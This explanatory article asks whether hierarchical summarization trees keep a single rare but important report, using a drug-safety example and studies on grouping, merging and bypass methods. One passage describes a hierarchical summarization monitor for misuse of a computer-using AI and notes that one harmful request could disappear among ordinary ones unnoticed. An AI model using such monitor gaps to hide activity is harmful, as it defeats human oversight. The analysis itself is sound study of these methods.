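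In *Storyline Trees*, Ou and Lapata (2026) repeated the comparison on whole novels with a newer model, Qwen3-30B. They divided each novel into scenes and built trees with three grouping rules. The first followed RAPTOR. The second linked each scene to its most similar scenes and looked for tightly connected communities in the resulting network. The third grouped only neighbouring scenes and started a new group whenever the next scene was too different from the current one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

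| Grouping rule | DetectiveQA (596 questions) | NovelQA (2,177 questions) | LiteraryQA (2,872 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, as in RAPTOR | 34.06 | 50.99 | 58.64 |
| Network of similar scenes | 33.89 | 50.07 | 57.83 |
| Neighbouring scenes only | 33.72 | 51.72 | 56.20 |

The gap between the first and third rules on DetectiveQA is two questions. Grouping neighbouring scenes did better by about 16 questions on NovelQA and worse by about 70 on LiteraryQA. Ou and Lapata tested significance only for another method, which builds the tree from the top down, and the 95% margin in that test on LiteraryQA was about 1.8 points either way. If the margin is similar here, the 2.4-point gap on LiteraryQA may be real and the other two are probably noise. Ou and Lapata suggest that grouping by similarity can connect related scenes from distant parts of a book, while grouping neighbours preserves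 the plot's continuity.

NovelQA also labels about a fifth of its questions as "detail" questions, which ask about minor facts that are hard to recover from coarse summaries. These are the closest thing in the data to a question about R. Ou and Lapata give separate results for them, but only for the top-down method, which scored 59% against 49% for a rival system without a storyline tree. Comparing the three grouping rules on those questions alone would tell us more about outliers than the overall scores do.

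Singh and Weems (2026), in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents*, compared RAPTOR with flat retrieval, which builds no tree and returns the original passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. They used 113 questions about five books and checked whether each system found the right chapter. RAPTOR's lead depended on how they scored its summaries. When a summary counted as a hit for every chapter that had contributed to it, RAPTOR found the right chapter 94.7% of the time, against 80.5% for flat retrieval. When a summary counted only for its main chapter, RAPTOR's score fell to 84.1%, a lead of four questions that is not statistically significant (p = 0.29). Only 20% of what RAPTOR returned came mainly from the right chapter, compared with 26% for flat retrieval.

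The more generous score can mislead anyone judging a summarization tree. R's batch contributes to a leaf summary, which contributes to the root, so in that sense the root "covers" all 400 reports. Singh and Weems's stricter score, which credits a summary only for its main subject, shows how much of such coverage can disappear. Neither score measures whether a particular fact is in the text.

### Using the question to form the clusters

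The methods described so far group texts without using the reader's question. *DTCRS* (Luo, Jian and colleagues, 2025) builds a different tree for each question. A model first writes a table of contents for the document and decides whether the question requires information from several sections. If so, it splits the question into simpler sub-questions. The software embeds these and uses them as the starting centres for the first round of clustering, one per sub-question. The centres can then move as the algorithm fits them to the text. Later rounds group the summaries by similarity alone.

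This produces far fewer summaries. In one comparison, documents averaged 252 pieces, and the first level of the tree had about 4 summaries with DTCRS and 54 with RAPTOR. Each DTCRS summary therefore covered at least 60 pieces on average, in at most 100 tokens. In a plain summarization tree, that much compression would leave very little room for R unless one of the sub-questions concerned the liver. This matters less in DTCRS because it also searches the original pieces.

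DTCRS answered 74.7% of QuALITY questions correctly with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 67.6% for RAPTOR. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, DTCRS scored 44.5 and RAPTOR 34.5 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. When Luo and colleagues removed the step that determines whether a question needs a tree, DTCRS's score fell to 37.2. Much of its advantage on QASPER therefore came from not using summaries for some questions, rather than from better clusters.

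The results by question type explain why. Plain retrieval scored 29.6 and RAPTOR 24.4 on questions whose answer is a specific passage in the paper, but RAPTOR scored 17.2 and plain retrieval 13.0 on questions that require combining and rephrasing information. Finding R's liver failure is more like the first type. So if the system can still search the originals, cluster summaries may be worse than no summaries for finding a lone fact.

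The office could borrow the idea by starting one cluster from "Did any patient suffer liver damage?" and others from similar questions about the heart, the kidneys and so on. The topic-outlier R would then fit in the liver cluster. The claim-outlier R would still be grouped there with the 99 normal results, unless the office worded the question so that its embedding was closer to failures than to normal tests. Someone would also have to think of the liver in advance, which may not happen if R is the first report of its kind.

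## Do mixed batches, or batches by author or rating, protect it better?

Grouping by topic can hide the claim-outlier R among reports of normal livers. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives a small example in which a cluster of two questions about booking train tickets and one about cancelling a ticket was summarized as "Questions about booking train tickets," which omits the cancellation. The office could avoid such batches by shuffling the reports, or by sorting them by author or rating. Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps R, and the closest studies measured something else.

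### What R gains from mixed company

If the office assigns reports to batches at random, the 99 normal liver reports spread over the whole tree. R's batch gets 99 × 19/399 of them on average, or about 4.7, so R contradicts about five reports in its batch instead of 19. "One of six liver tests showed liver failure" is harder to dismiss than one in 20. Random assignment helps less when R is a topic outlier, because the other reports in its batch differ from it under either rule.

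The drawback of mixed batches is that R competes with points from other topics. In the earlier example, a model that ranked points by support omitted R once five other points had at least two supporting reports each. A mixed batch will often contain five such points, while a batch of liver reports may not. Suppose five complaints each appear in 80 of the 400 reports. Each complaint has a 92% chance of appearing at least twice among the 19 other reports in R's batch. If the complaints occur independently, all five do so about two times in three, and the model omits R. A model that gives enough weight to importance would still keep it.

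R may also be overlooked even when its neighbours are unlike it. In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) put one relevant document among four or six unrelated ones, labelled each as relevant or irrelevant, and asked for a summary of the relevant one only. The summaries were noticeably worse when that document was neither first nor last. The models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Newer models are much better at finding a document in the middle of the input, but R won't have a label marking it as relevant.

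### What the merge receives

A random batch of 20 has about a 98% chance of containing at least two normal liver reports. Nearly every leaf summary could therefore mention normal liver tests, and the merge would receive that finding up to 20 times and R's liver failure once. With topical batches, the 100 liver reports fill five batches, so the merge receives the normal finding about five times.

The same happens with headaches and every other common complaint. Twenty mixed batches produce 20 similar leaf summaries that use most of their 300 tokens on the same few subjects. If the merge gives repeated points more weight, R is less likely to survive than it would be with topical batches. If the merge removes repetition first, the 20 statements about normal livers are reduced to one, and R competes with much less text.

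*TopicMerge* (2026) gives some indirect evidence against mixing. In its system, a language model decides which clusters of texts to join into larger topics, and it made worse decisions when it started from a few coarse clusters with mixed topics than when it started from many small, uniform ones. But deciding whether two clusters belong together is a different task from summarizing them, so mixed batches could lead to worse merging decisions without causing a model to leave a liver failure out of a summary.

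### Linked reports

Some reports are significant mainly when read together. Two such reports have only about a 4.8% chance of sharing a random batch (19 in 399, as given earlier). The ten reports that each mention dark urine in passing have a slightly better chance of being grouped, because there are more of them. The chance that at least one batch receives three or more is about 20%, and the chance that all ten go to different batches is 7%.

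Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a way to locate this kind of loss. They divide a long text into chunks, have a model process each chunk, and have another call combine the results. The share of the ideal score that the whole system keeps is then a product:

share kept = task factor × merge factor × model factor

The task factor is an ideal merge's score on ideal chunk outputs, divided by the score of a perfect answer. These ideal outputs still have to obey the length limit. The merge factor is the real merge's score on those ideal outputs, divided by the ideal merge's score. The model factor is the real merge's score on the real outputs, divided by its score on the ideal ones.

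For R, the task factor is close to 1, because one leaf call can recognize a confirmed liver failure and has room to mention it. For the dark urine it is lower, because a 300-token leaf summary can't list every minor symptom in 20 reports. If the task factor is 0.5, the total can't exceed 0.5, however good the model and the merge are.

Changing the instructions can sometimes raise the task factor. In one of Xu and colleagues' test tasks, the system must find the second-smallest number in a long list. If every call returns the second-smallest number in its own chunk, the merge may never receive the right answer, so their system has each call return the two smallest. The office could similarly tell every leaf call to list minor signs of liver trouble, but only if someone has already thought to look for it. Xu and colleagues' framework explains why scattering linked reports is harmful, but they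 divided texts into consecutive chunks and so did not measure how much a different grouping rule would help.

Grouping by similarity can put at least some related items in the same batch. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) describes a system that extracts items from batches of text and then checks for matches between batches. Its method of batching similar passages left about 47% fewer pairs to compare across batches than other clustering methods did. The test did not include random batches, which would presumably have left more. Grouping by similarity would help with the ten mentions of dark urine only if the embedding of a 1,000-token report reflects a passing remark, which is doubtful.

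### Topic or star rating?

*Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett, 2022) comes closest to a direct comparison of grouping rules. It used GPT-3.5 to summarize 100 reviews per hotel, with a separate summary for each aspect, such as rooms, food or service.

In their topic pipeline, the model gave every sentence a one-word topic, and software matched that topic to the nearest aspect. For each aspect, the model then summarized the matching sentences in chunks of roughly 30, repeated this until fewer than 35 sentences remained, and wrote the final summary. The rating pipeline grouped whole reviews by the score the reviewer gave the hotel, summarized each group, and combined the results.

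To check the summaries, Bhaskar and colleagues broke them into simple statements and had software count the review sentences that supported each one. The table gives the percentage of statements with each level of support, in the first layer of summaries and in the final summary.

| Supporting review sentences | By topic, first layer | By topic, final | By rating, first layer | By rating, final |
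|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 22.8 | 23.7 | 27.4 |
| One | 16.8 | 16.9 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Two to four | 18.1 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| Five or more | 46.2 | 41.0 | 34.4 | 29.6 |

Grouping by topic produced fewer unsupported statements, and later summarizing raised their share by about four percentage points under either rule. But the second row, which covers statements with exactly one supporting sentence, is closer to R's situation. These made up 22% of the text when the groups followed ratings and 17% when they followed topics. Grouping by rating may therefore preserve more one-off reports, but the figures don't establish this because they are shares of what the summaries contain, and nobody counted the one-off reports that the summaries omitted.

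The comparison also has two confounds. Only the topic pipeline removed sentences about other aspects before summarizing, so the model received less irrelevant text. The rating pipeline truncated any group too long for GPT-3.5. A hotel's reviews came to about 16,000 words, so the model probably never received part of the largest groups. Either difference could account for the gap of about five points in unsupported statements.

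Bhaskar and colleagues also define a faithful summary as one that selects the viewpoints with the most support. By that standard, a summary with a sentence about R is less faithful than one that uses the sentence for headaches. Their measure suits a traveller choosing a hotel, but a drug-safety office that used it to choose a grouping rule could end up with the rule that removes R most reliably.

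In the medicine example, a star rating corresponds to the outcome that the patient or doctor reported. Grouping by outcome would put R with other reports of bad outcomes, away from the 99 normal liver tests, and those reports would get their own leaf summaries. But as with a severity code, if the form records R's outcome as "recovering", R goes into a batch with patients who had a headache for a day.

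In *Decomposed Opinion Summarization with Verified Aspect-Aware Modules*, Li, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested grouping by topic on newer models, though against a different alternative. They summarized the peer reviews of 100 scientific papers, with about 15 reviews per paper. One method extracted passages about each of five aspects, such as novelty or clarity, summarized each aspect and combined the results. The other summarized each review separately and then summarized those summaries. With Llama 3.1 70B, grouping by aspect scored 0.97 out of 1 for covering the aspects that the reviews discussed, and summarizing by review scored 0.84. With the 8B model, the scores were 0.90 and 0.79.

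Naming the aspects in the prompt did not produce this gain. Both models scored 0.72 when they received the aspects but did the whole task in one step. The measure favours the winning method, because Li and colleagues detected aspects in the summaries with the same module that their method uses to find them in the reviews. The measure also has little to do with claim outliers, because a final summary that says "reviewers found the method sound" completely covers the aspect of soundness even if one of the 15 reviewers found a fatal error.

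### One author per batch

Grouping by author works best when the evidence consists of several things one person did. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses this approach to detect misuse of a version of Claude that can operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site, but thousands of such requests from one user could be a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that judges requests one at a time can miss the click farm because each request looks harmless by itself.

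The system first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. A second call, which can receive hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, then reports on the overall pattern of use. Its prompt contains descriptions of known kinds of harm, along with instructions to flag other clearly harmful use and to cite representative interactions so that a person can check them. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the prompt hadn't explicitly described.

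Staff compared the first-step summaries, which each cover a single interaction, with the originals. They judged 96% of these summaries accurate enough to decide whether the use was harmful and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues say that the second-step summaries, where one unusual interaction could disappear among hundreds of ordinary ones, were highly reliable in practice, but they give no figures.

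The way staff checked the second step also makes omissions hard to notice. A reviewer first read the summary of a user's activity. If it suggested a violation, the reviewer looked at the cited interactions and a random sample of others. If the summary left out a user's only harmful request, the reviewer had no reason to look further. Sumers and colleagues also didn't compare grouping by user with any other rule. They present the system as a complement to Clio, which looks for patterns across many users.

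The drug-safety office could similarly batch reports by patient, doctor or hospital. If one patient reports tiredness in March, dark urine in April and yellow skin in May, batching by patient puts the three reports together, and a model should connect them easily. Under random grouping, the chance that all three land in the same batch is 19/399 × 18/398, or about 0.2%. But if ten patients at ten hospitals each mention dark urine once, grouping by patient or hospital puts each mention in a different batch, which is worse than shuffling.

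R's batch depends on how many reports its author sends. If a doctor sends only R, it gets its own batch or joins a batch of leftover reports. If a hospital sends 20 reports a week, R goes into a full batch, which may be almost as mixed as a random one.

### One source per batch

The office could also give every report its own leaf call, as Cunningham and colleagues did with parliamentary speeches. *MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with GPT-4 on debatable questions such as "Is law school worth it?", using about ten documents per question. One call plans the topics, then separate calls each search a single document for arguments on them. The system collects the arguments in an outline and writes the summary from it.

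They measured the share of documents that the summary cited. On questions from a debating website, with three topics per summary, their system cited 87%. Summarizing each document alone and merging the summaries reached 79%, and grouping similar documents together reached 71%. Putting everything in one prompt reached 59%, although that prompt, like the others, told the model to use as many documents as possible.

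The eight-point gap between separate documents and similar groups may arise because each grouped document competed with its nearest neighbours. The gap shrank to about five points (86% and 81%) with five topics instead of three. The methods also differed in other ways, since the grouped version wrote each paragraph of the summary directly from one cluster.

Balepur and colleagues isolated the effect of separate calls better in a test of their own design. When they put extracts from all the documents in one prompt instead of querying each document separately, the share of documents represented under each topic in the outline fell from 79% to 47% on one set of questions and from 78% to 46% on the other. Reading documents separately clearly kept sources from being ignored. The test is weaker evidence about rare claims, because the minority side had 35 to 38% of the documents on average, and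 a citation doesn't show that the summary included a document's most important point.

Summarizing each report in a separate leaf call also postpones the hardest decision, because the office must still choose which summaries to merge together. Even if each summary is only 50 tokens, the 400 reports leave 20,000 tokens to condense at the next level.

### Does grouping in stages keep more or less?

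In *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*, Hsu, Mei and Wang (2025) tested several arrangements on material similar to the office's. They took 30 topics from published medical reviews, with about 25 studies per topic, and used a one-sentence claim from each study as input. In the flat version, a model received all the claims in a list. In two others, it received them in one prompt under category headings, which were written by a model in one version and revised by experts in the other. In the recursive version, it summarized each of the expert-revised categories and then summarized the summaries, as in a summarization tree.

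Experts then compared each summary with ten of the original abstracts and rated, from 1 to 5, how well it covered each study's main claim. Other experts chose between pairs of summaries. These are the results for the small model Mistral-7B, the only one tested in all four versions:

| Arrangement | Average length in words | Coverage (1 to 5) | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 515 | 3.86 | 36% |
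| Headings by a model | 354 | 3.25 | 39% |
| Headings by experts | 301 | 3.81 | 37% |
| Recursive, experts' categories | 252 | 3.51 | 58% |

The recursive summaries covered slightly less than the flat ones but were half as long. The standard errors were about 0.2, so the difference in coverage could easily be due to chance. The headings matter, because the version with expert headings covered almost as much as the flat list in 60% of the words, while the version with the model's own headings had the lowest coverage.

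An office that tests its tree by asking staff which summary they like should worry about the last column. Experts preferred the recursive summaries because they were clearer and simpler, but across the study the experts' preferences didn't correlate with coverage. A reader who doesn't open the reports can't tell when a summary leaves out R.

Hsu and colleagues did not include random categories, so their results can't separate the effect of medical categories from the effect of working in stages. But the experts judged each study separately, so someone could still use their ratings to learn about outliers by checking whether studies that were alone in a category got lower ratings than studies that shared one.

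Older results suggest that the model matters as much as the arrangement. Ravaut and colleagues tested five models on 225 documents or sets of documents whose important content did not come at the start. They compared a single pass with a two-level tree that divided the text into blocks of about 1,500 words. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-2, which measures how many two-word sequences a summary shares with one written by people. The tree raised Mistral-7B's score from 7.2 to 10.8 but lowered GPT-3.5's from 12.3 to 8.6.

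In tests by Ravaut and colleagues, a tree seems to have helped mainly when the model couldn't handle the full text well in a single pass. On sets of news articles, the closest match to separate reports, the tree hurt the three models that had done best in a single pass and slightly helped the two that had done worst. Ravaut and colleagues suggest that trees helped with scientific papers, but not with other texts, because papers have clear sections. Their detailed scores don't fully fit this explanation, since GPT-3.5 did worse with the tree on scientific papers too, and Mistral-7B did better with it on every kind of text.

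*Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (2026) reports a more favourable result from comparing ways to summarize clusters of software requirements for cars. Summarizing small batches and then combining the summaries scored 4.30 for completeness, 1.11 points above a single pass, and kept more of the numbers. Like R, each requirement may contain a figure that appears nowhere else. But the batches came from clusters of similar requirements, so the result is evidence for summarizing in stages, not for any particular way of forming the batches.

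### A planted report

An experiment could settle the question. Researchers would add a report like R to 399 others, build a tree, and check whether the liver failure appears in that report's leaf summary and in the root summary. They would then repeat this with the same model, prompts, batch size, summary lengths and merges, changing only the grouping rule. They would test at least random mixing and grouping by similarity, author, outcome and order of arrival.

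Grouping by similarity or author produces groups of unequal size, so the researchers would have to divide or combine them into batches of 20 to avoid testing batch size as well. They would also need to put R at each position in its batch equally often under every rule. Otherwise a rule could do better only because it tends to put R first. The researchers could rotate R through the 20 positions, since trying every order, as Ma did with three articles, is impractical with 20 reports.

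The researchers should plant many different reports, one at a time, including both topic outliers and claim outliers, because a report as dramatic as liver failure might reach the root summary under any rule. They also need trees with no planted report, to measure how often the model mentions liver failure anyway because of what it learned in training. Some trees should contain a harmless oddity, such as the complaint about the colour of the box, because a rule that keeps every oddity would fill the root summary with trivia. They should also repeat some calls unchanged, which Hida and colleagues did not do, to measure how much the output varies by chance.

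Scoring both the leaf summaries and the root matters because a grouping rule can help at one level and hurt at the other. Suppose that mixing gets R into 90% of leaf summaries but only 40% of those mentions survive the merge, while grouping by similarity gets R into 60% of leaf summaries and 60% survive. R then reaches the root 36% of the time under either rule. Someone who checked only the leaf summaries would recommend mixing, and someone who checked only the root would conclude that grouping makes no difference. Scoring R only as "present" or "absent" would also be too crude, because "one serious event occurred" preserves much less of R than "one patient had confirmed liver failure".

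The test is affordable. The researchers would need about 350 trees per rule to distinguish a 60% survival rate from a 70% one with reasonable confidence. At the earlier price of about $4 per tree to read 400 reports in batches, this would cost about $1,400 per rule, plus output and merges. To test only the leaf level, they could run just R's own batch for each tree, at about 20 cents per run, or $70 per rule.

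A second test on the same trees could plant ten reports that each mention dark urine, then check whether the root summary includes the pattern. If the arguments above are right, mixing should do badly on this test even if it does well with R, and grouping by author should succeed only when the ten reports come from the same place.

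## How does the way branches join change an outlier's weight?

Even if the leaf summary keeps R, a later merge can drop it. Whether R reaches the reader depends on how many texts enter each merge, which ones merge first, and whether any text can skip the merges.

### Weight along a path

A simple model shows the direction of the effect. Suppose every text is a number and every summary is the plain average of its inputs. A batch of n texts then gives each text a weight of 1/n, and every later merge divides that weight again:

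weight of R = 1/n₁ × 1/n₂ × ... × 1/nₖ

Here n₁ is the number of reports in R's batch, n₂ is the number of summaries in the merge above it, and so on up to the root.

With 20 batches of 20, R weighs 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400, like every other report. If the office instead groups the reports by similarity into 20 clusters of unequal size and merges one summary per cluster, R's weight depends on the size of its cluster. R weighs 1 × 1/20 = 1/20 if it is alone in its cluster, and 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000 if it is in a cluster of 100. In a root summary of 300 tokens, a topic outlier in its own cluster would get 15 tokens, and a claim outlier among 99 normal liver reports would get 0.15 tokens.

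The weights always add up to 1, so R can only gain weight if other reports lose it. When R weighs 1/20, the other 399 reports average about 1/420 each. A lone complaint about the colour of the box would gain just as much weight in R's place.

The office could instead weight each cluster summary by the number of reports it covers. A cluster of 100 then counts for 100/400 of the root, and R's weight is 100/400 × 1/100 = 1/400. If R is alone in its cluster, its weight is also 1/400. Weighting by size therefore cancels the effect of grouping. It treats all reports equally but leaves R with less than one token.

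An extra merge can also lower R's weight. A cluster of 100 reports needs five batches of 20. If the office merges those five leaf summaries into a cluster summary before the root merge, R's weight is 1/20 × 1/5 × 1/20 = 1/2,000. If the five go straight into the root merge with the summaries of the other 19 clusters, R's weight is 1/20 × 1/24 = 1/480, about four times as much.

None of these figures predicts what a language model will write. A model doesn't average its inputs, and a root summary either mentions the liver failure or omits it. Models also give some inputs more influence than others, as Ma's test showed with the first article. A prompt that stresses serious events could also affect the summary more than any of these ratios.

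Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *H-Mem+*, analyse a similar model for a different purpose. Their system stores long conversations under a hierarchy of summaries, and they calculate how far a change at the bottom can disturb the top. Suppose each item is the average of k items one level below, and an update changes at most m of those k, each by at most δ. The change h levels up is then at most

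(m/k)ʰ × δ

For one report in the medicine tree, m is 1, k is 20 and h is 2, which again gives 1/400. Zeng and colleagues present this as an advantage because the upper levels stay stable while details change. For the drug-safety office, that stability means adding R barely changes the root.

Zeng and colleagues warn that arranging free-form summaries in a tree does not make them behave like averages. Their own system doesn't average the level below either, since it extracts separate text for each level.

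### Which summaries merge first?

Merge order affects the weights once a tree has more than one level of merging. Suppose R has its own leaf summary, there are 19 others, and a merge can take at most five texts. If the office merges the 20 summaries in four groups of five and then merges the four results, R weighs 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20. If it first merges the other 19 into four texts and adds R's summary in the final merge, R weighs 1/5.

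A rule that merges similar summaries first tends to produce the second arrangement, because an outlier resembles nothing else. Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-RAG*, describe such a rule in a system that answers questions about many documents. One model turns the question into a list of things to look for, and a separate agent searches each document and writes up its findings. The system then combines the findings as follows:

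1. It converts each text into an embedding and measures the distance between every pair.
2. It joins all the texts into one tree by agglomerative clustering, taking the distance between two groups as the average distance between their members.
3. It works up the tree from the bottom and fills batches of up to 750,000 tokens, so the most similar texts share a batch.
4. A model merges each batch into one text.
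5. The system repeats the process on the merged texts until only one is left. If a round would not reduce the number of texts, it puts them all in one batch.

R's summary would join the tree late in step 2, so it would probably end up in one of the last batches, either alone or with other leftover summaries. The merge prompt's instruction to keep a repeated fact only once would then leave more room for R, but its instruction to discard anything tangential to the question could remove R if the question was about sleep.

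Akay and colleagues tested the system on 102 questions, each with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of financial reports or academic papers. The findings always fitted into a single batch, so the system never had to choose which texts to merge first. It scored 58.1 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for ordinary retrieval and 68.0 for a model that read all the documents at once. Those scores are evidence about searching documents separately, and Akay and colleagues acknowledge that repeated merging remains untested.

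### Joining early or late

The difference between early and late joining is largest when a model keeps one running summary. It merges the first two leaf summaries, merges the result with the third, and continues until it has added all 20. If each merge averages its two inputs, the last leaf summary weighs 1/2 and the first weighs 1/2¹⁹, or about one in 524,000.

The first leaf summary also goes through 19 rewrites, while the last goes through one. If each rewrite independently keeps R's finding 90% of the time, the finding survives 19 rewrites about 14% of the time. A balanced tree that merges texts in pairs needs at most five rounds for 20 summaries, and the finding survives five rewrites about 59% of the time. A single merge of all 20 involves only one rewrite, but R has to compete with 19 other summaries at once. The single merge is better for R only if it keeps the finding more than 59%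 of the time.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares merging passages one pair at a time with merging them in a tree. Its system, MergeRAG, retrieves passages for a question and merges them in pairs until they fit a length limit. Reducing N passages to M one pair at a time takes N − M merges, and an early passage may go through all of them. Merging many pairs in each round limits each passage to about log₂(N/M) merges, rounded up.

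With one method of choosing pairs, the tree improved word overlap with the correct answers by at least 4% on three sets of questions that require combining facts. With another method, it gained 0.5 to 1.5%. On a fourth set, TriviaQA, scores fell slightly. These effects are much smaller than we would expect from the 90% example, perhaps because the model was given the question and could use it to choose which facts to keep.

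MergeRAG starts with the passages that seem least relevant, so a passage like R could join early and be rewritten more often than the rest. That may still be better than leaving it out. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts, this approach scored 35.5, compared with 23.8 for keeping only the five most relevant passages.

Theory gives a reason to limit the number of rewrites, but not an estimate of how much each one loses. *MaxIM* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, if each update of a running summary loses at most ε of the relevant information, t updates lose at most t × ε. If ε is 0.05 bits, 20 updates could lose 1 bit, which is enough to erase the record of whether there was a liver failure. This is only an upper limit. A summary with enough room for everything relevant can be updated in a way that loses nothing.

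*KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) cites an analysis of errors in ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. In that analysis, ChatGPT often recorded the relevant evidence early but then altered it while compressing the history.

Late joining has drawbacks too. If the claim-outlier R joins only at the root, the merge combines "liver tests were normal" from one branch with "one patient had liver failure" from another, and the proportion of patients affected can't be calculated unless the leaf summaries give counts. Late joining therefore suits a source that is decisive by itself, while clues that matter only in combination, such as the ten mentions of dark urine, should be joined early.

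### Ways around the merges

A bypass lets a source's content reach the reader, or a later merge, without passing through every summary in between. The simplest bypass keeps the original reports searchable. H-Mem+ searches both its summaries and the original conversation, ranks the results together, and gives the answering model the original text. On 180 questions, removing direct search of the conversation lowered the word-overlap score from 54.8 to 49.9. The 95% interval for the drop was 0.6 to 8.6 points, so the benefit is probably real but could be small.

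Kfir and Kfir also review a comparison in which GPT-4o answered 92% of 97 questions about past conversations correctly when it read the full history, while ChatGPT, running the same model with its own memory system, answered 58%. The two setups differed in more than compression. In another comparison, by the vendor of a retrieval system, retrieval did better than reading the full history. Kfir and Kfir also cite a finding that compressing conversations into short facts lowered accuracy overall but helped with questions that drew on several conversations.

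Keeping the originals searchable helps only a reader who thinks to ask about the liver. Even then, the system may find R but leave it out when fitting the results into a limited space.

A merge can also use the source text when there is no question to answer. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested this with Llama 3.1 on 151 sets of court documents and 194 books, averaging more than 130,000 tokens each. They cut each text into chunks of 8,000 tokens and built a tree. In some versions, each merge received source passages along with the summaries, while in others the passages replaced the summaries.

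They chose the passages in one of three ways. A trained program extracted key sentences, a search tool looked for passages that matched the summary, or the model cited passages while summarizing and the software kept the most cited ones. To score the final summary, they split both it and an expert's summary into single facts and measured how well the two sets matched. The table gives the 70B model's scores out of 100.

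| What each merge received | Court documents | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Summaries and retrieved passages | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| Summaries and cited passages | 46.8 | 40.8 |
| Extracted sentences only | 42.7 | 23.5 |
| Retrieved passages only | 43.8 | 25.4 |
| Cited passages only | 40.6 | 21.8 |

Adding extracted or retrieved text to the summaries raised scores by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Replacing the summaries with this text lowered them a lot, especially for books. Source passages describe one event at length, which leaves less room for others, and the resulting summaries often focused on casual dialogue or scenery. With the 8B model, giving merges four times as much room for passages raised the score for books from 23.3 to 27.9, still far below the 38.4 for summaries and retrieved passages together.

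Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand. With both summaries and extracted sentences, 72.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1% for plain merging and 48.8% for extracted sentences alone. One book is very little evidence, but the three methods rank in the same order on the automatic scores.

These methods are better at correcting a summary's account of an event than at restoring an event it left out. The search tool uses the summary as its query, so if R's leaf summary doesn't mention the liver, nothing in the query directs the search to R's passage. The extraction program doesn't use the summary, but Ou and Lapata trained it to pick sentences that match summaries by Llama 3.1 70B, so it may miss the same events. Each later merge also selects only from passages that the previous level kept, so a passage dropped in the first selection can't return.

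A separate list avoids that repeated selection. *ConCise* (2026) proposes a record that a system adds conclusions to but never compresses again. The argument relies on the data processing inequality, which implies that rewriting a running summary cannot restore a lost fact if no later step retrieves it again. That condition fits R, since no other report contains its finding.

The office could have each leaf call list its most serious event in about 15 tokens, and software could copy the 20 entries unchanged to the end of the root summary. This would add about 300 tokens and remove the risk of losing R in a merge. The leaf call that reads R would still have to identify it as the most serious event in its batch, and the list would grow with the number of batches.

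### When many sensors observe the same thing

Engineers studied trees that compress information long before language models existed. *Data Fusion Trees for Detection* (Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win, 2008) is about a network used to decide between two hypotheses, such as "no intruder" and "intruder". Each sensor makes its own noisy observation and sends a short message to a relay. Each relay condenses the messages it receives into one, and a final node, the fusion centre, makes the decision.

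The network can raise a false alarm or miss an intruder. Tay and colleagues keep the probability of a false alarm below a fixed limit α and ask how quickly the probability of a miss, β, falls as the number of sensors n grows. For large n, roughly,

β ≈ e^(−gn)

where a larger g means that misses become rare faster. As a benchmark they use a network in which every sensor sends its message directly to the fusion centre. A tree of relays might seem certain to do worse, because every relay throws information away. Their main result is that a tree can achieve the same g, even if each relay sends only one bit.

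A network with two relays shows why. Each relay receives messages from half the sensors and makes its own decision, with a false-alarm probability of at most α/2. The fusion centre decides "intruder" if either relay does, so the total false-alarm probability is at most α. The network misses an intruder only if both relays do. Each relay misses with a probability of about e^(−gn/2), so the network misses with a probability of about e^(−gn), the same as without relays.

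The result depends on three conditions, one of which is that the tree's height stays below a fixed limit as the network grows. In a long chain, the miss rate seems to fall more slowly than exponentially. *Error Probability Bounds for M-ary Relay Trees* (2012) reports that in a balanced tree with branches joined in pairs, the exponent grows only in proportion to √n, where n is the number of sensors. Quadrupling the sensors therefore doubles the exponent, whereas it would quadruple the exponent in a direct network.

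Almost all nodes must also be sensors, so each relay generally has to serve many of them. If each relay serves only two sensors and each sensor is right 80% of the time, Tay and colleagues' formulas give a g of 0.71, compared with 0.83 without relays.

Finally, the goal must be to reduce misses while holding false alarms to a fixed limit. If the goal is instead to make both errors as rare as possible, a tree generally does worse than direct messages. *Bayesian Detection in Bounded Height Tree Networks*, by Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win, shows that errors still fall exponentially in that case and gives conditions under which a form of majority rule is best.

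The medicine tree looks like a good fit for the theory. It has only two levels of calls, and 400 of its 421 nodes are reports. If the question is whether the medicine commonly causes headaches, the theory is a reasonable guide, because every report is a noisy observation of the same fact. Losing some reports does little harm, since many others carry the same information.

These results assume that the sensors' observations follow the same distribution and are independent once the truth is fixed, so every sensor carries some evidence about the intruder. R breaks this assumption because it alone carries the evidence on whether any patient had a confirmed liver failure. Suppose the leaf call keeps R's finding 90% of the time and the merge keeps it 90% of the time. The tree then misses the liver failure 19% of the time. Going from 400 reports to 4,000 can't lower that figure, and may raise it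 because the added reports compete for space. Tay and colleagues say that trees whose sensors don't meet this assumption are largely unexplored.

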